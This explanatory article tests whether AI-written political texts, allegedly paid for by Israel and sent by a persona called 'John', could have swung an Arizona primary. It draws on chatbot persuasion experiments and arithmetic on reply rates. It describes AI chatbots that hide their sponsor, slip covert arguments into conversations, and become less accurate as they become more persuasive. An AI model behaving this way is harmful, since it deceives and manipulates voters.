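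The estimate of 21 is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 24.9. The estimate of 1 has an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. On a fuller scale made from three questions, the hidden arguments had a detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The hidden arguments had so little effect partly because people rarely encountered them. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it touches on jobs, money and AI, which people often discuss, but the chatbot still raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Four people in ten never encountered it. Even for those who did encounter an argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A typical hidden conversation included 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

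Other experiments also show that chatbots argue well once a conversation is under way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, debaters from world championships and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. Its four experiments collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000.

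The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

Phone texts imposed much the same limit in the Friends for Peace case. "John" wrote to Jessica in messages of a sentence or two over three days. A chatbot working that way probably loses much of what made the AI systems in the experiment so effective.

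Hackenburg had also led a larger study, published in *Science* in 2025, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. Long conversations full of information were the most persuasive there too. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Velez and colleagues quote the researchers' caution that people might not sustain such demanding conversations outside a survey.

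These studies mainly concern opinions on issues, but Hause Lin and colleagues tested preferences between candidates in experiments published in *Nature* the same year. Before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were closer to 10 points. A chatbot can change how people feel about a candidate, but these chatbots openly argued for one, and the published Friends for Peace texts never mention a candidate.

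### From a paid conversation to an unexpected text

The Friends for Peace texts fall somewhere between the hidden arguments and the open conversation in Velez's experiment. "John" hid who his client was, but anyone who wrote back was soon in an open conversation about Israel, so the 21-point result is the more relevant of the two for those people.

It is probably too high for them, though. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views about it, and they expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. Many Democrats had firm views on Israel by 2026. The researchers also measured opinion straight after the open conversation, whereas someone who texted with "John" in late June might not have voted until 21 July. In a related test, in which a chatbot presented social media favourably, about 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later.

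Suspicion may also have reduced the effect. Beth Surdut and Jessica didn't know who was writing to them, and both were wary from early on. Participants in the open conversation could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it was still persuasive, but they had signed up for a university study.

Conversations that lasted for days and replies tailored to the recipient could have made the texts more effective. Recipients might have given the arguments less weight if they had known that Israel was paying for them.

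The biggest difference is that researchers pay people to take part. Velez's participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks. Most people who get an unexpected text delete it.

Changing someone's mind about Israel is also a long way from changing their vote. In the national poll from May, 74 per cent of Democratic voters opposed sending Israel more aid. Suppose the same was true of the people who voted in this primary:

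74% opposed to aid + 62% for Stanton − 100% = 36%

At least 36 per cent of them would then have opposed the aid and voted for Stanton anyway. The real number may be lower, since the district is less liberal than some and independents could vote too. Still, many people evidently chose Stanton for reasons other than Israel. His statement that American taxpayers should stop subsidising Israel's defence budget may have made the choice easier for them. A voter whom "John" persuaded to support military aid might already have been planning to vote for Stanton.

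### SparkFire's 45 per cent

SparkFire advertises a "45 percent conversion rate", which The Intercept takes to suggest that the conversation persuaded almost half of the recipients.

In marketing, a conversion is any action the client wants from a customer, such as a purchase, a click on a link or an answer to a question. SparkFire's 45 per cent figure means little without knowing what counted as a conversion and whether the percentage is of everyone who received a text, everyone who replied or everyone who reached the end of a conversation. There is also no sign of a comparison group to account for people who already agreed with the sender before the conversation began.

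Another company's figures make the broadest reading very hard to believe. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that about 5 to 10 per cent of people respond to its AI texts, and that about 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more messages. If SparkFire's response rate is similar, at least 90 per cent of recipients never reply, so a conversation can't have persuaded 45 per cent of them.

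Santalucia's numbers are reasonably consistent with each other. He said Vector's 2.5 million texts that year led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If each text went to a different person, his percentages would give between 12,500 and 50,000 long exchanges.

He also sells the service, so the rates he gives are more likely to overstate its success than understate it, and his company writes on behalf of candidates whom voters may already know. Texts from a stranger at an unknown group might do worse. Stefanie Party, who lives in Cleveland and sometimes gets five political texts a day, told NPR, "You really can't tell who they're coming from." Jessica Alter, who helps Democrats with digital marketing, said political texting worked until campaigns overused it, although it can still help raise turnout.

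### A worked example

SparkFire has not revealed how many people in the district it texted. As an illustration, 100,000 people would equal nearly a quarter of the district's registered voters. The campaign would then have been heavily targeted, because texting two million Americans at random would have reached less than a twentieth as many people there.

Vector's rates give the following numbers of replies and long conversations:

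100,000 × 5% to 10% = 5,000 to 10,000 replies

5,000 × 10% = 500 long conversations at the low end

10,000 × 20% = 2,000 long conversations at the high end

Suppose that every one of these people was going to vote for Newkirk in the primary, and that everyone whose opinion about Israel changed switched to Stanton. These are very generous assumptions about the texts' effect. The table shows how many votes would have switched, depending on how persuasive the conversations were.

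| Share who switch | Among 500 to 2,000 long conversations | Among all 5,000 to 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Velez's hidden arguments) | 5 to 20 | 50 to 100 |
| 21% (Velez's open conversation) | 105 to 420 | 1,050 to 2,100 |
| 45% (SparkFire's claim) | 225 to 900 | 2,250 to 4,500 |

Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so Newkirk would have needed 7,004 of Stanton's votes to win. Even the largest number in the table is well short of that, and it depends on SparkFire's claim being true of everyone who replied, including those who only asked "who is this?"

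The estimate is much lower under more realistic assumptions. Only about one in seven of the district's registered voters voted in the Democratic primary. If the people in the 2,000 long conversations were typical of the district, about 270 of them voted in it, and a 21-point effect would have moved fewer than 60 votes. People willing to argue with a stranger about Israel are probably more likely than average to vote, so their turnout could have been two or three times as high. Even then, the effect would have been fewer than 200 votes, and smaller still after excluding people who already supported Stanton or didn't base their vote on Israel.

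If 21 per cent of long conversations switched a vote, switching 7,004 votes would take about 33,400 of them, all with people who were going to vote for Newkirk. At Vector's best rates, SparkFire would have had to text about 1.7 million people to get that many conversations, four times the number of registered voters in the district.

The texts might also have discouraged some of Newkirk's supporters from voting, but they would have had to keep more than 14,000 of them at home to change the result, since each lost vote changes the margin by only one. It is hard to see how the texts would have changed the votes of people who read the opening and never answered, since it only asked for a minute to talk.

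The texts may even have won Newkirk some votes. Recipients who found out who was behind the texts could have resented them, and Newkirk used them to argue that Israel was interfering in American politics. The complaint also brought him attention that a candidate with $151,000 could not easily have bought. It is impossible to tell whether the texts cost him votes or won him some, but the effect was probably small either way.

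### Close races and failed attempts

A few hundred votes can decide an election. Mayes won her office in 2022 by 280 votes out of about 2.5 million. If a campaign like the one in the example had switched 420 votes in that race, the margin would have changed by 840, which could have altered the result. Velez and colleagues warn that effects as small as the ones they found could matter in a close election.

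Such races are rare, and a foreign government would have trouble identifying them in advance. Arizona's closest House race in November 2026 was in the 2nd District, where the Republican incumbent, Eli Crane, won by 3,446 votes. By the same reasoning, reversing that result would have taken about 8,200 long conversations, or texts to about 410,000 people at Vector's best rates.

The example also reveals little about the broader change in American opinion that Israel was paying for, because one primary is too small and too short a test. A 1-point shift among millions of people would be worth something to Israel even if it never decided an election, and it might show up years later in how members of Congress vote on aid.

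Stanton's 14,007-vote margin suggests that the texts had little influence, but it has no bearing on whether anyone tried to help him. Newkirk could still be right that someone at SparkFire chose the district because of its primary. The ban on foreign election spending and the FARA labeling requirement both apply even if the messages persuade no one.
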